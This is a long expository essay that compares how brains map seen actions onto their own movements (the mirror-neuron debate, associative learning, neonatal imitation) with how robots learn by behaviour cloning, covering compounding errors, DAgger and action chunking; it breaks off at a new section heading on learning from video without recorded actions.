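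To identify goals, a brain area must therefore respond alike to actions that look different but achieve the same result. There is some evidence that premotor cortex does this. Kohler and colleagues (2002) found that 15% of the monkey mirror neurons they tested responded to the sound of an action alone, such as a peanut shell cracking. Hickok suggests that the monkey has learned to associate the sound with the movement, which would make the cells fire whether or not they represent the movement's meaning. Michael and colleagues cite a stimulation study by Cattaneo and colleagues (2010), which found signs that some human premotor cells respond to the goal of a seen action whichever body part performs it.

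In a stricter test, Wurm and Caramazza (2019, *Distinct roles of temporal and frontoparietal cortex in representing actions*) scanned people's brains while they watched videos of actions and while they read sentences about actions, then trained a classifier to tell the actions apart from the recorded activity. In the left premotor cortex, the nearby inferior frontal gyrus and part of the parietal cortex, the classifier worked only when it was trained and tested on the same medium. When it was trained on videos and tested on sentences, or the reverse, it worked only in the posterior part of the left temporal cortex, which is not a motor area.

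This failure might only mean that the experiment was too weak to detect a shared pattern. Wurm and Caramazza therefore compared how well the data fitted each possibility. The Bayes factors for the frontal and parietal areas were between 0.11 and 0.21, so the data were roughly five to nine times more likely if there was no shared pattern than if there was one.

This result alone doesn't rule out a role for mirror areas in identifying goals, because a brain area could represent the goals of actions we see but not of actions we read about. Heyes and Catmur combine the result with a 2015 study by Wurm and Lingnau to conclude that mirror areas represent concrete actions, such as opening a particular bottle, and not the abstract goal "to open". The talk *Motor Mindreading?* quotes their conclusion.

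*A shared neural code for the physics of actions and object events* (2023) trained a classifier on brain responses to sentences about people acting, such as a boy kicking a box, and tested it on responses to sentences about objects, such as a ball hitting a box. It performed above chance in several areas, including the left ventral premotor cortex. So that area seems to carry some slightly abstract information about a type of event, whoever or whatever causes it. But this is hardly evidence of understanding a person's goal, since a ball doesn't have one.

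What the premotor cortex represents also depends on the watcher's task. In *Top-down modulation of visual action perception* (2025), activity in the left premotor cortex distinguished hand actions from foot actions when the task concerned the body part, and actions aimed at people from actions aimed at objects when the task concerned the target. Left parietal activity distinguished hand from foot actions in all three tasks. Bougou and colleagues' findings from participant RD are another reason to doubt that people automatically understand the actions they see, because his parietal cortex represented a video only when he needed to attend to it.

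### Reading the intention

The best-known evidence about intentions comes from Fogassi and colleagues, who recorded 165 cells in the inferior parietal lobule that were active when a monkey grasped something. The monkey either grasped food and ate it or grasped an object and put it in a container. In 106 of the cells (64%), firing during the grasp depended on what the monkey was going to do next. Of these, 77 fired more before eating and 29 before placing.

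The monkeys moved a little faster when they were going to eat, with a peak wrist speed of 68.4 cm per second, compared with 62.8 before placing. To check whether speed explained the difference, the researchers put the container next to the monkey's mouth. This made placing the fastest movement, at 74.8 cm per second, but all 18 cells they tested kept their preference. The preference also remained when the monkey grasped the same food in both conditions.

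The researchers then had an experimenter perform the two actions while they recorded from 41 mirror neurons in the same region. Of these, 31 (75.6%) fired differently during the experimenter's grasp depending on whether eating or placing followed. The researchers compared acting and watching in 19 cells, and 16 had the same preference when the monkey acted as when it watched. Because the difference appeared before the experimenter's hand moved to the mouth or the container, Fogassi and colleagues concluded that these cells let the monkey recognize the experimenter's intention.

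But the monkey could see whether there was a container, and Fogassi and colleagues acknowledge that this clearly indicated what the experimenter was going to do. The monkey could therefore have predicted the outcome from the container, and the parietal cells could merely have reflected that prediction. Hickok proposes a mechanism for this. When a monkey grasps food to eat, its motor system prepares to open the mouth and predicts how the food will feel. Cells that receive these predictions would fire more for eating than for placing, and watching someone else could set off the same predictions by association. A cell's preference also doesn't show what the monkey understood. *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding* criticizes the whole line of research on this point, arguing that a valid experiment has to measure understanding as well as firing, because otherwise the argument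 is circular.

Press, Heyes and Kilner (2010), in *Learning to understand others' actions*, defend a middle position in which context is central. Their example is a person in the street who raises a hand, either to hail a taxi or to swat a wasp. The movement alone doesn't show which, so the watcher starts from the context. Seeing a taxi leads the watcher to expect a certain intention, then a goal that would serve it, then a movement that would achieve that goal. The watcher's brain compares the predicted movement with the observed one and revises its guess to reduce the error. This is a version of predictive coding, a general theory of how the brain interprets what it senses.

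A simplified calculation, with invented numbers, shows where the motor system would come in. Suppose the context makes hailing 20 times as likely as swatting, but the movement is so jerky that it would be four times as likely from someone swatting. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{hail}\mid \text{movement})}{P(\text{swat}\mid \text{movement})}=\frac{P(\text{movement}\mid \text{hail})}{P(\text{movement}\mid \text{swat})}\times\frac{P(\text{hail})}{P(\text{swat})}=\frac{1}{4}\times 20=5,$$

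so hailing is still five times as likely. On Press and colleagues' account, the watcher's own motor system helps to supply the $\frac{1}{4}$, because it can predict how an arm would move for each purpose. The 20 comes from the context, as it did from the container in Fogassi's experiment.

This account shows that mirror neurons could help people read intentions even if they develop through ordinary learning, but it doesn't show that they actually help. Someone who had watched enough people hail taxis and swat wasps might learn to tell the two gestures apart by sight alone. Press and colleagues call this an open empirical question and fault Hickok for treating it as settled. Training can make a person's little-finger muscles respond to the sight of a moving index finger. Hickok took this as evidence against the theory because the trained people "presumably" did not confuse the two fingers,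 but Press and colleagues point out that nobody had tested whether they did.

Bonini and colleagues cite more direct evidence. In one experiment, researchers stimulated parietal areas whose activity predicted the intention behind a reach, and people became worse at judging intentions from hand movements. This fits the middle position well, but, as with the premotor experiment, disrupting an area that only tracks the hand's movement would also make such judgements worse. Heyes and Catmur conclude from patient, stimulation and decoding studies that mirror areas help with low-level processing, such as distinguishing types of grip, but not with inferring intentions. Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2022) reached the same conclusion in *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions*.

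The "broken mirror" theory goes further and attributes autistic people's social difficulties to faulty mirror neurons. Yates and Hobson (2020), in *Continuing to look in the mirror*, found insufficient support for the theory, and Bonini and colleagues accept that there is no conclusive evidence for it.

### Copying movements

The defenders have changed their position. Bonini and colleagues no longer think that the brain simply matches each seen action to the observer's plan for the same action. They now emphasise that mirror areas help the observer plan a response. When your friend picks up an egg, you might copy the movement or hold out a bowl.

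The two camps agree most about copying. Heyes and Catmur find strong evidence from patients, brain stimulation and brain imaging that mirror areas play a causal role in copying the form of body movements, which is imitation in the strict sense. Bonini and colleagues call imitation one of the most widely accepted roles of the human mirror system.

Hickok argues that we can't simply use the monkey recordings to support findings about human imitation, because adult macaques don't imitate, and that some of the early imaging evidence was weak. A much-cited study of finger movements by Iacoboni and colleagues (1999) found as much activity when people looked at a still hand, or at a rectangle with a cue they had learned to respond to, as when they watched a hand move. This activity seems more like preparing to move than matching a seen movement. Heyes and Catmur's conclusion is based on later and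 broader evidence, but it also concerns brain areas, and nobody has shown that the mirror neurons within them are responsible for imitation.

This is still the more useful result for the argument from people to machines, which depends on the brain mapping a seen action onto the watcher's own motor system. A causal role in copying is evidence that people have such a mapping and use it. It is weaker evidence about learning, since people can also copy movements they already know. It also gives little support to Skild AI's claim that people "internalize the intent" of what they watch. If mirror areas represent how your friend's thumbs move while cracking an egg, you can copy the movement, but you have to find out some other way whether the recipe needs the yolk whole.

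## How a brain comes to match seen actions to its own

A mirror neuron can exist only if something has connected the sight of an action to the command for it. How hard that is depends on the action. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007), in *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System*, call hand movements "perceptually transparent" because they look similar whether you or someone else makes them. But the view still differs. When you crack an egg, your hands reach away from you, while the hands of a friend across the counter reach towards you. In one set of monkey recordings, 74% of mirror neurons responded differently depending on the viewpoint. Facial expressions are "opaque" because you feel your own frown but see only other people's. People can still copy both hand movements and facial expressions, and researchers have two main explanations of how.

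### The inherited account

On the inherited account, evolution supplied the match. Cook, Bird and colleagues, who reject this account, describe it in *Mirror neurons: from origin to function* (2014). Some ancestors of today's monkeys and humans had a stronger genetic tendency to develop mirror neurons. They understood others' actions better and left more offspring, so the tendency spread. On this account, experience may help the cells mature, but it isn't the main reason that a cell pairs the sight of a pinch with the command to pinch. In 2009, Gallese and colleagues suggested that the links start to form before birth, between motor regions and regions that will later handle vision.

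The evolutionary account depends on the claim that mirror neurons helped animals understand actions, which is disputed. Some of the cells also respond to things no ancestral monkey encountered. Cook and colleagues point to cells that fire at the sound of crumpling plastic or the sight of pliers gripping food, and many of these cells respond more strongly to such stimuli than to a bare hand.

### The associative account

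Heyes (2010), in *Where do mirror neurons come from?*, argues that the brain comes to match seen actions to its own through associative learning, the process by which Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal for food. A young animal has visual cells that respond to the sight of actions and motor cells that help produce them, but the connections between the two are weak and haphazard. When the animal repeatedly sees and performs an action at about the same time, the connection between the corresponding cells strengthens.

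The simplest version of this idea is Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Let $s$ be 1 when a visual cell fires and 0 when it doesn't, and let $m$ be the same for a motor cell. The strength $w$ of the link between them then changes by

$$\Delta w = \eta\, s\, m,$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose that $\eta$ is 0.1, that every link starts at 0.1, and that a motor cell fires if it receives more than 0.5 from the visual cells. (All these numbers are invented.) A baby looks at her own hand and moves her index finger six times. Each time, the cell for the sight of that finger and the cell for moving it fire together, so the link between them gains 0.1 and ends at 0.7. If the baby now sees someone else's index finger move, her own index-finger cell receives 0.7 and fires, although she isn't moving. It has become a mirror neuron.

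Now suppose that a second baby starts with the same weak links but moves her little finger six times while watching someone else's index finger move:

| | Link from sight of index finger to moving index finger | Link from sight of index finger to moving little finger |
|---|---|---|
| Both babies, at the start | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First baby, after 6 matching movements | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Second baby, after 6 reversed movements | 0.1 | 0.7 |

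When the second baby sees an index finger move, her little-finger cell now fires and her index-finger cell does not. Heyes calls a cell with such a mismatched link a counter-mirror neuron. The rule produces counter-mirror neurons as readily as mirror neurons, because it doesn't depend on whether the sight resembles the movement.

This rule is too crude, since links can only grow and every coincidence strengthens them. Heyes holds that one event must also predict the other. A simple way to add this is to subtract the averages, $\bar s$ and $\bar m$:

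$$\Delta w = \eta\,(s-\bar s)(m-\bar m).$$

If a baby's links are still weak, and she sees each finger move half the time and moves each of her own half the time, each reversed movement adds 0.025 to the mismatched link and subtracts 0.025 from the matching one. If the movements she sees and makes are paired at random, the gains and losses cancel out. Cook and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's tendency to mirror changed only when what they saw predicted what they did.

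Babies can get the necessary experience for hand movements by watching their own hands. For facial movements they need mirrors or other people, and Cook and colleagues argue that other people provide plenty of this experience. Adults imitate an infant about once a minute when they are face to face. Older children also see others move in time with them during dance or sport. Sound can help too. If a baby hears the same smack when she smacks her lips and when her mother does, she can use the sound to connect seeing the movement with making it.

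The two accounts can also overlap. Del Giudice and colleagues suggested in 2009 that evolution gave infants the habit of watching their own hands, and that ordinary learning then teaches the brain to match seen actions to its own. Heyes accepts that the habit would help, but thinks that if it evolved for anything, it was probably to help infants learn to control their hands.

### Training people to mirror the wrong finger

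If people learn the match, the right training should be able to reverse it. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes tested this by sending a magnetic pulse into volunteers' motor cortex while they watched a video of a hand. The researchers measured the resulting twitch in two muscles, which move the index finger and the little finger sideways. Each muscle normally twitches more when the person watches the corresponding finger move. The researchers measured 44 people, chose the 16 who showed this pattern most clearly and divided them at random into two groups.

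Both groups then did 864 training trials. One group moved whichever finger they saw move. The other group moved the little finger when they saw the index finger move, and vice versa. This was harder, and that group took 450 milliseconds to respond on average, compared with 275 for the matching group, though they got faster with practice.

A day later, the researchers repeated the original measurement. The matching group had not changed, but in the other group the pattern had reversed, and the index-finger muscle now twitched more when they watched a little finger move. Both groups had seen and made the same movements equally often, so the difference must have come from how the training paired them. Choosing people with an unusually clear first result wouldn't explain the reversal, because it tends only to make the second result look weaker and should have done so in both groups.

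The trained group might have been recalling the instruction to move the other finger. Barchiesi and Cattaneo proposed in 2012 that the training changes only a later response based on such recall and leaves the original mirror response intact. Cook and colleagues reply that the 2012 test probably measured responses to the finger's position, not to its movement. They cite a newer experiment in which the effect of training appeared 200 milliseconds after the seen movement, as early as normal mirror responses do.

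Muscle twitches also don't show which brain areas changed. In *Through the looking glass*, Catmur, Gillmeister and colleagues trained 20 people for three days to raise a hand or a foot when they saw one raised, and scanned their brains a day later. Half were trained to raise the limb they saw, and half to raise a hand on seeing a foot and a foot on seeing a hand. The premotor and parietal areas thought to contain human mirror neurons responded more to the sight of hands in people with matching training, and more to the sight of feet in people with reversed training.

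These experiments show that adults can relearn the match, but not that infants learn it in the first place. Heyes concedes this, but argues that evolution usually protects important traits from ordinary variations in experience, so an hour or two of odd training shouldn't overturn one. This argument doesn't seem decisive, because evolution could have supplied a rough match at birth that learning can change, especially since everyday life seldom contains hundreds of reversed trials in a row. A more direct test would be to train monkeys to make one grip while seeing another and then record from their mirror neurons. Heyes proposed this in 2010, but four years later Cook and colleagues knew of no systematic study of this kind.

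### Whether newborns imitate

Newborns have never seen their own faces and have had little time to learn from anyone else's. If they can copy facial expressions, they must be born with at least part of the match between the movements they see and their own. In 1977, Meltzoff and Moore reported that infants a few weeks old copied adults' facial and hand gestures, such as sticking out the tongue. Their first experiment had only six infants, but *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* credits this line of work with popularising the idea of an innate module for imitation.

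The main difficulty in showing that babies imitate is that they stick out their tongues for many reasons. Cook and colleagues cite experiments in which flashing lights and lively music also made babies do it. Researchers must therefore show that babies do it more after seeing someone stick out their tongue than after other interesting sights or sounds.

Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, ran the most thorough test of whether newborns imitate. They showed 106 infants 11 displays, including facial expressions, hand gestures, sounds and a spoon poking out of a tube, at one, three, six and nine weeks old, and counted how often the infants made each of nine gestures during every display. Infants stuck out their tongues more when they saw someone do the same than when they saw the spoon,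 but no more than when they saw an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. None of the nine gestures was more frequent during the matching display than during every other display.

The data also show how a smaller study could mistakenly find imitation. When Oostenbroek and colleagues compared the tongue display only with the open mouth, as many earlier studies had, they found apparent imitation at one week and nine weeks, but the apparent imitation disappeared when they used the happy face as the comparison.

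Heyes (2016), in *Imitation: Not in Our Genes*, took the result to mean that people learn to imitate. Meltzoff and colleagues replied in 2017 that the study's methods could explain the failure to find imitation, and concluded from a new analysis of the same data that the infants had imitated. *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls that analysis "statistically liberal" and post hoc. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019), in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, analysed videos of 42 newborns frame by frame and found that they copied tongue, head and finger movements. Later in their responses, the newborns also held back similar movements that didn't match, which general excitement would not easily explain.

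Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, in *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, combined 336 results from 26 papers and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is fairly large. But small, imprecise studies tended to report the largest effects, as one would expect if researchers had left failures unpublished. Supporters of newborn imitation had proposed many reasons why some studies fail, such as how long the adult performs the gesture or how the experimenter holds the baby. Davis and colleagues tested 13 of these, and none explained why results differed between studies. The results did differ by research group, and six of the 16 groups consistently found imitation.

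Either those groups have a technique that nobody has written down, or their choices in running and analysing the studies produced the effect. Davis and colleagues leave both possibilities open, although all seven worked on the 2016 study that found no imitation. A replication across many laboratories, ManyBabies 6, is planned.

The evidence is firmer for older infants. Zijlstra, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *The development of play face mimicry*, report that infants reliably mimic positive expressions from about seven months, or from five months when they can also hear the matching sound. By then infants have had plenty of time to learn to match the expressions they see to their own, but the delay doesn't prove that they learn it, since inherited traits such as adult teeth can also appear after birth.

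To find out whether paired experience makes the difference, researchers have to change how much of it infants get. Richmond, Parrett and colleagues (2026), in *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation*, gave four-month-olds a toy book with a mirror to play with every day for two weeks, but covered the mirror in half of the books. Afterwards, infants whose mirror was uncovered showed more activity over the right sensorimotor cortex when they watched other babies' faces move, but their own facial muscles were no more likely to copy what they saw.

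This only partly supports the associative account. The infants may have linked seeing a face with moving their own face in general, without learning which movement goes with which sight. The brain result is also fragile, because 34 of the 52 infants had no usable recording from before the training. The researchers filled these gaps with group averages, although comparing only the later recordings gave the same result.

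### Watching without moving

The associative account has the better direct evidence, though nobody has shown that it explains how infants first acquire the match. If it is right, watching alone cannot create a link between sights and commands. In both versions of the rule above, if the watcher never moves, $m$ and its average are always 0, so the link never changes. A system trained only on video of other people could not learn this way either, however much video it had, because it has no commands of its own to pair with what it sees.

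Video alone wouldn't be enough on the inherited account either, since a neural network has no ancestors to inherit a match from. On both accounts, someone watching a friend crack an egg already has links between sights and commands that a video of it doesn't contain. But if people get those links from experience, a machine might get them the same way, by watching itself move. Teleoperation logs already record a robot's commands alongside its camera images, which often show its own arm. They provide something like a baby's experience of watching her own hands, but not of having someone else copy her.

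A brain can also learn to match its own actions to those of a body that looks different. Cook and colleagues describe an experiment in which people spent about 50 minutes opening and closing a hand in time with a robotic pincer. Before the training, seeing the pincer prompted less automatic copying than seeing a human hand, but a day after it, the pincer prompted just as much. Press, Catmur and colleagues (2012), in *fMRI Evidence of 'Mirror' Responses to Geometric Shapes*, found mirror responses to plain shapes after people had paired them with hand actions. A robot might therefore learn to link the sight of a human hand to commands for its own gripper, if it had enough experience of the two together.

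## Copying recorded actions, and how errors build up

A robot trained on teleoperation logs only has to learn which command goes with which camera image. The operator has already solved the correspondence problem of matching human movements to the robot's, by working out how to make the gripper do what a hand would do. Behaviour cloning treats the robot's task as ordinary supervised learning, much like teaching a network to label photographs.

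### How behaviour cloning works

Suppose an operator drives a robot through cracking an egg 50 times, and a computer logs 200 moments each time. The data set then contains 10,000 pairs $(o_i, a_i)$ of an observation and the operator's action. The network takes an observation and gives a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to make this loss as small as possible:

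$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid o_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs. A pair contributes little if the network gave the operator's action a high probability (0.11 for a probability of 0.9) and a lot if it gave a low one (4.6 for 0.01). Once trained, the policy runs in a loop: it receives an observation, outputs an action, the robot carries it out, and the sensors deliver the next observation.

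The loss measures only agreement with the operator's actions, so nobody has to define a well-cracked egg. This is much of the method's appeal. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that demonstrations capture behaviour that is hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

The method goes back to a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes the network, which received a video image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarse range-finder image, and chose among 45 steering directions. Pomerleau first trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images instead of a person's driving, pairing each image with the direction that would bring the van to the centre of the road. It then drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for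 Autonomous Navigation* reports the next step, in which Pomerleau trained the network while a person drove. After the person had driven for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road it had not seen.

Engineers still train robot policies largely this way, though with far bigger networks and data sets. These policies include vision-language-action models, which are built on a pretrained vision and language model (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*).

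A language model that learns to predict human text is also cloning behaviour. The observation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) describes next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning. The loss is the same as the one above. Text is unusually convenient for this because it records every word the writer chose, in a vocabulary the model can also use. But when the model writes, its own earlier tokens become part of its next observation, so a mistake can lead it into text unlike anything a person wrote.

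### Why small mistakes grow

Pomerleau had already identified the main weakness. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so a recording of good driving never shows how to get back there. If the network lets the van drift towards the verge, it receives an image unlike any in its training data. To fix this, he shifted each camera image sideways in software, seven steps of 25 centimetres in each direction, and adjusted the recorded steering to match. This worked because simple geometry gives the right steering for a shifted van, but there is no comparable formula for how a gripper should respond when an egg is slipping out of it.

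Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy chooses a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the states the demonstrator visited. Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the demonstrator's. Then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon.$$

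With an error rate of 0.01 and a task of 100 steps, we would expect one mistake per run if mistakes had no effect on later steps. The bound allows an extra cost of $100^2\times 0.01=100$, which is the highest cost possible. So the bound doesn't guarantee that a policy that matches the demonstrator 99% of the time will do anything useful. At a smaller error rate of 0.0001, the bound is 1 for 100 steps and 4 for 200, so doubling the number of steps quadruples the bound.

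The square arises because a mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps and can spoil up to $T$ steps. Suppose that after the first mistake every later step also goes wrong. The policy is still on track after $t$ steps with probability $0.99^t$, so the expected number of bad steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right)\approx 37.$$

That is well below 100 but far above 1. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a milder case, in which a second mistake can cancel the first. Its formula for that case gives about 29.

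More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track with no barriers. The kart kept falling off at about the same rate however many laps of human driving they added, because the laps were very similar and hardly ever showed a recovery.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

The solution Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

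1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy perform the task, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data set, train a new policy on all of it, and go back to step 2.

When the kart drifts towards the edge, the expert's answer is to steer back, and the next policy learns from that. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the policy no longer fell off the track.

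DAgger brings the growth in cost down from the square of $T$ to $T$ itself:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon,$$

apart from a small constant. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states the policy itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. To prove this, Ross and colleagues imagine the expert taking over one step later each time. Each extra step under the learner adds at most $u\epsilon$ on average, so $T$ steps add at most $uT\epsilon$. If a wrong turn costs three steps to put right, the example above gives an extra cost of 3 instead of 100.

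This depends on the expert being able to recover from mistakes, for example by steering a kart back to the middle of the track. If a mistake ruins the rest of the task, as crushing an egg might, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with $T^2$. DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training, which can be expensive or impossible. And the policy has to fit a wider range of states than before, so its error rate may be higher.

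### When the length of the task stops mattering

For more than a decade, the squared penalty was the standard theoretical argument against plain behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the penalty often disappears.

Their argument depends on how mistakes are spread across demonstrations, which an average error rate doesn't show. A policy that disagrees with the expert on 1% of steps in 100-step demonstrations might make one mistake in every demonstration, so that nearly every run leaves the expert's path. Or it might get one demonstration in 100 wrong from start to finish and the rest exactly right, so that 99% of runs are perfect. Ross and Bagnell's bound uses only the average, so it has to allow for a mistake in every run.

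Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that a run departs from the expert's actions anywhere. Until the first departure the learner and the expert are in the same states, so nobody needs to know what the policy would do afterwards. With the logarithmic loss above, this probability shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, whatever their length. If $J$ now stands for reward instead of cost, and the expert always does the same thing in the same state, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

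$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network could represent, and $R$ is the highest possible total reward. The number of steps doesn't appear. If the robot earns 1 for an open egg and 0 otherwise, a longer task carries no penalty. If it earns something at every step, $R$ grows with $T$ and so does the gap, but not with the square. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap did not widen as the tasks got longer.

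The result assumes that the policy uses the same weights at every step, as nearly all modern networks do. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the old penalty returns. The result also assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly. That is doubtful for robots, since a human operator usually senses more than the robot does. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* finds that without this assumption errors can grow again, and that efficient training methods can only partly prevent it.

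To perform as well as the expert would without mistakes, a learner also needs demonstrations that are free of them. If an expert makes a mistake on 1% of steps, about 37% of demonstrations with 100 steps have no mistakes, but only about one in 23,000 demonstrations with 1,000 steps has none. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that a learner limited to demonstrations collected in advance from such an expert may need exponentially more of them as the task gets longer. A learner that can ask the same unreliable expert about the states it reaches itself avoids this growth. They also tested this by having a student language model write its own solutions to maths problems while a teacher model judged them token by token. When the teacher was noisy, this worked much better than cloning the teacher's solutions.

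### Movements that can't be copied exactly

A language model can choose exactly the token a writer chose, but a robot's target position is a continuous number, and a learned policy will almost never match the operator's exactly. The policy therefore departs from the expert at the first step under Foster and colleagues' measure. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that low error on this measure is unattainable for continuous actions. The important questions are how far the robot is from the expert and whether that gap grows.

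A simple model with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose each step adds a new error of 0.01 mm and multiplies the existing error by $\lambda$:

$$e_{t+1}=\lambda e_t+0.01.$$

After 100 steps, the robot is 0.1 mm off if $\lambda$ is 0.9, 1 mm off if it is 1, and 1.4 metres off if it is 1.1. Engineers call a system stable if disturbances die out, as they do when $\lambda$ is below 1.

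Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning can be unsafe even if the robot is stable both by itself and under the expert's control. They construct pairs of stable systems that the learner can't tell apart using the demonstrations. The expert's corrections in one system would destabilise the other, so whatever corrections the learner copies, it risks making errors grow exponentially. In their simulation, sending no commands eventually did better than any learned policy, because the system settled down by itself.

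This is a worst case, and it applies to simple policies, whose output changes smoothly with the current state and has at most a fixed amount of randomness. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also used continuous commands, and its performance held up. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable without control, no method that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in errors.

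Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) describe two fairly simple ways around the problem in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. If the system is stable by itself, the policy can output a long enough series of actions at a time, so that it reacts less often to its own errors. Many robots are stable in this way because a fixed controller keeps pulling the arm towards the target position. If the system is not stable, engineers can add random noise to the expert's commands during some demonstrations, so that the recordings include the expert's corrections of many small errors. Unlike DAgger, this doesn't require going back to the expert after training.

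Many vision-language-action models round each continuous command to one of a fixed set of tokens, which introduces a small error at every step. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) show that the effect of these errors grows only polynomially with the length of the task, provided the system is stable and the policy responds smoothly to changes of state.

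### Predicting several actions at once

Producing a series of actions from one observation is called action chunking. The policy predicts the next $k$ actions, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy uses a new camera image. Some robots act for as long as a second on one observation. Lazzati and colleagues report that nearly every large robot policy of recent years uses chunking. This is odd, because one would expect a robot to do better if it used new images more often.

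They compared several versions on simulated tasks, mostly with 50 human demonstrations each for the Libero tasks. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts:

| | New action from each image | Chunks | One action at a time, from an older image | One action at a time, from images of randomly varying age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
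| Tool Hang (one precise assembly task) | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero, a policy that chose each action separately but from an older image did about as well as chunking, or better, so chunking's benefit there can't come from making fewer decisions. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the result partly to pauses in the demonstrations. When operators opened a drawer, they stopped at the handle before pulling. The images during the pause all look alike, so the latest image alone doesn't show when to pull. An image from before the pause shows how long ago the arm arrived. An older image also predates some of the robot's drift, so it looks more like the demonstrations. On Tool Hang, a fixed delay was not enough, but varying the delay worked nearly as well as chunking. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that chunking helps by combining predictions made from images of different ages, much as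 averaging several forecasts is often more accurate than relying on one.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested the role of the demonstrator's memory more directly. When they trained policies on automated demonstrators that used only the current state, choosing a new action at every step generally worked best. In one furniture-assembly task, reducing the build-up of errors with a variant of DAgger changed the best chunk length much less. Policies with a long enough memory of past images also did best without long chunks, although a longer memory gives a policy more chances to learn spurious cues.

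Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that chunking helps even when the demonstrator needs no memory and the policy sees the full state. Zeng and colleagues suspect that too little training data made errors build up unusually fast in one such test. Chunking also makes up for what the policy can't remember, so its success is poor evidence of how much compounding error matters in practice.

### Recording how to recover

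Several recent projects deliberately collect corrections. In *RaC* (2025), a person who sees a robot failing first moves it back to a state from which it has succeeded before, then shows it how to continue. On three tasks for two-armed robots (hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight lid and packing a takeaway box), this gave higher success rates than the same approach with full demonstrations, or than a version of DAgger in which people only step in and correct the robot. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) combines human corrections with reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves from rewards for its own attempts. It roughly halved failures on tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry, but the combined result doesn't show how much the corrections contributed.

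In these methods a person notices the robot's mistakes. Someone who copies a friend's egg-cracking badly can usually notice their own mistake. They see bits of shell in the bowl, know that the result is wrong, and fish them out or hit the next egg less hard. A cloned policy also receives an image of the shell, but its training never marked any image as a bad outcome, and it just outputs the action the network computes for that image. The cloning loss doesn't supply a warning signal, but engineers can add one, for example by making the robot stop and plan again when the policy's confidence drops.

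Ross and colleagues saw this clearly when they cloned an expert program that played Super Mario Bros. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the demonstrations never showed what to do when Mario was right up against one. The cloned controller often left him stuck there, on stages that an average human player would find fairly easy. Its input covered the last four frames and the last six actions, enough to show that Mario wasn't moving, but it had no examples of a different action to take in that situation until DAgger supplied them.

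## Learning from video that contains no recorded actions

Behaviour cloning needs the demonstrator's action at every step, and ordinary video doesn't include it. Someone watching a friend crack an egg has the same problem, because they can't see the commands that reached the friend's muscles. Learning a policy from such video is called imitation from observation, and most methods for it first find a substitute for the missing actions.

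### Inferring actions from their effects

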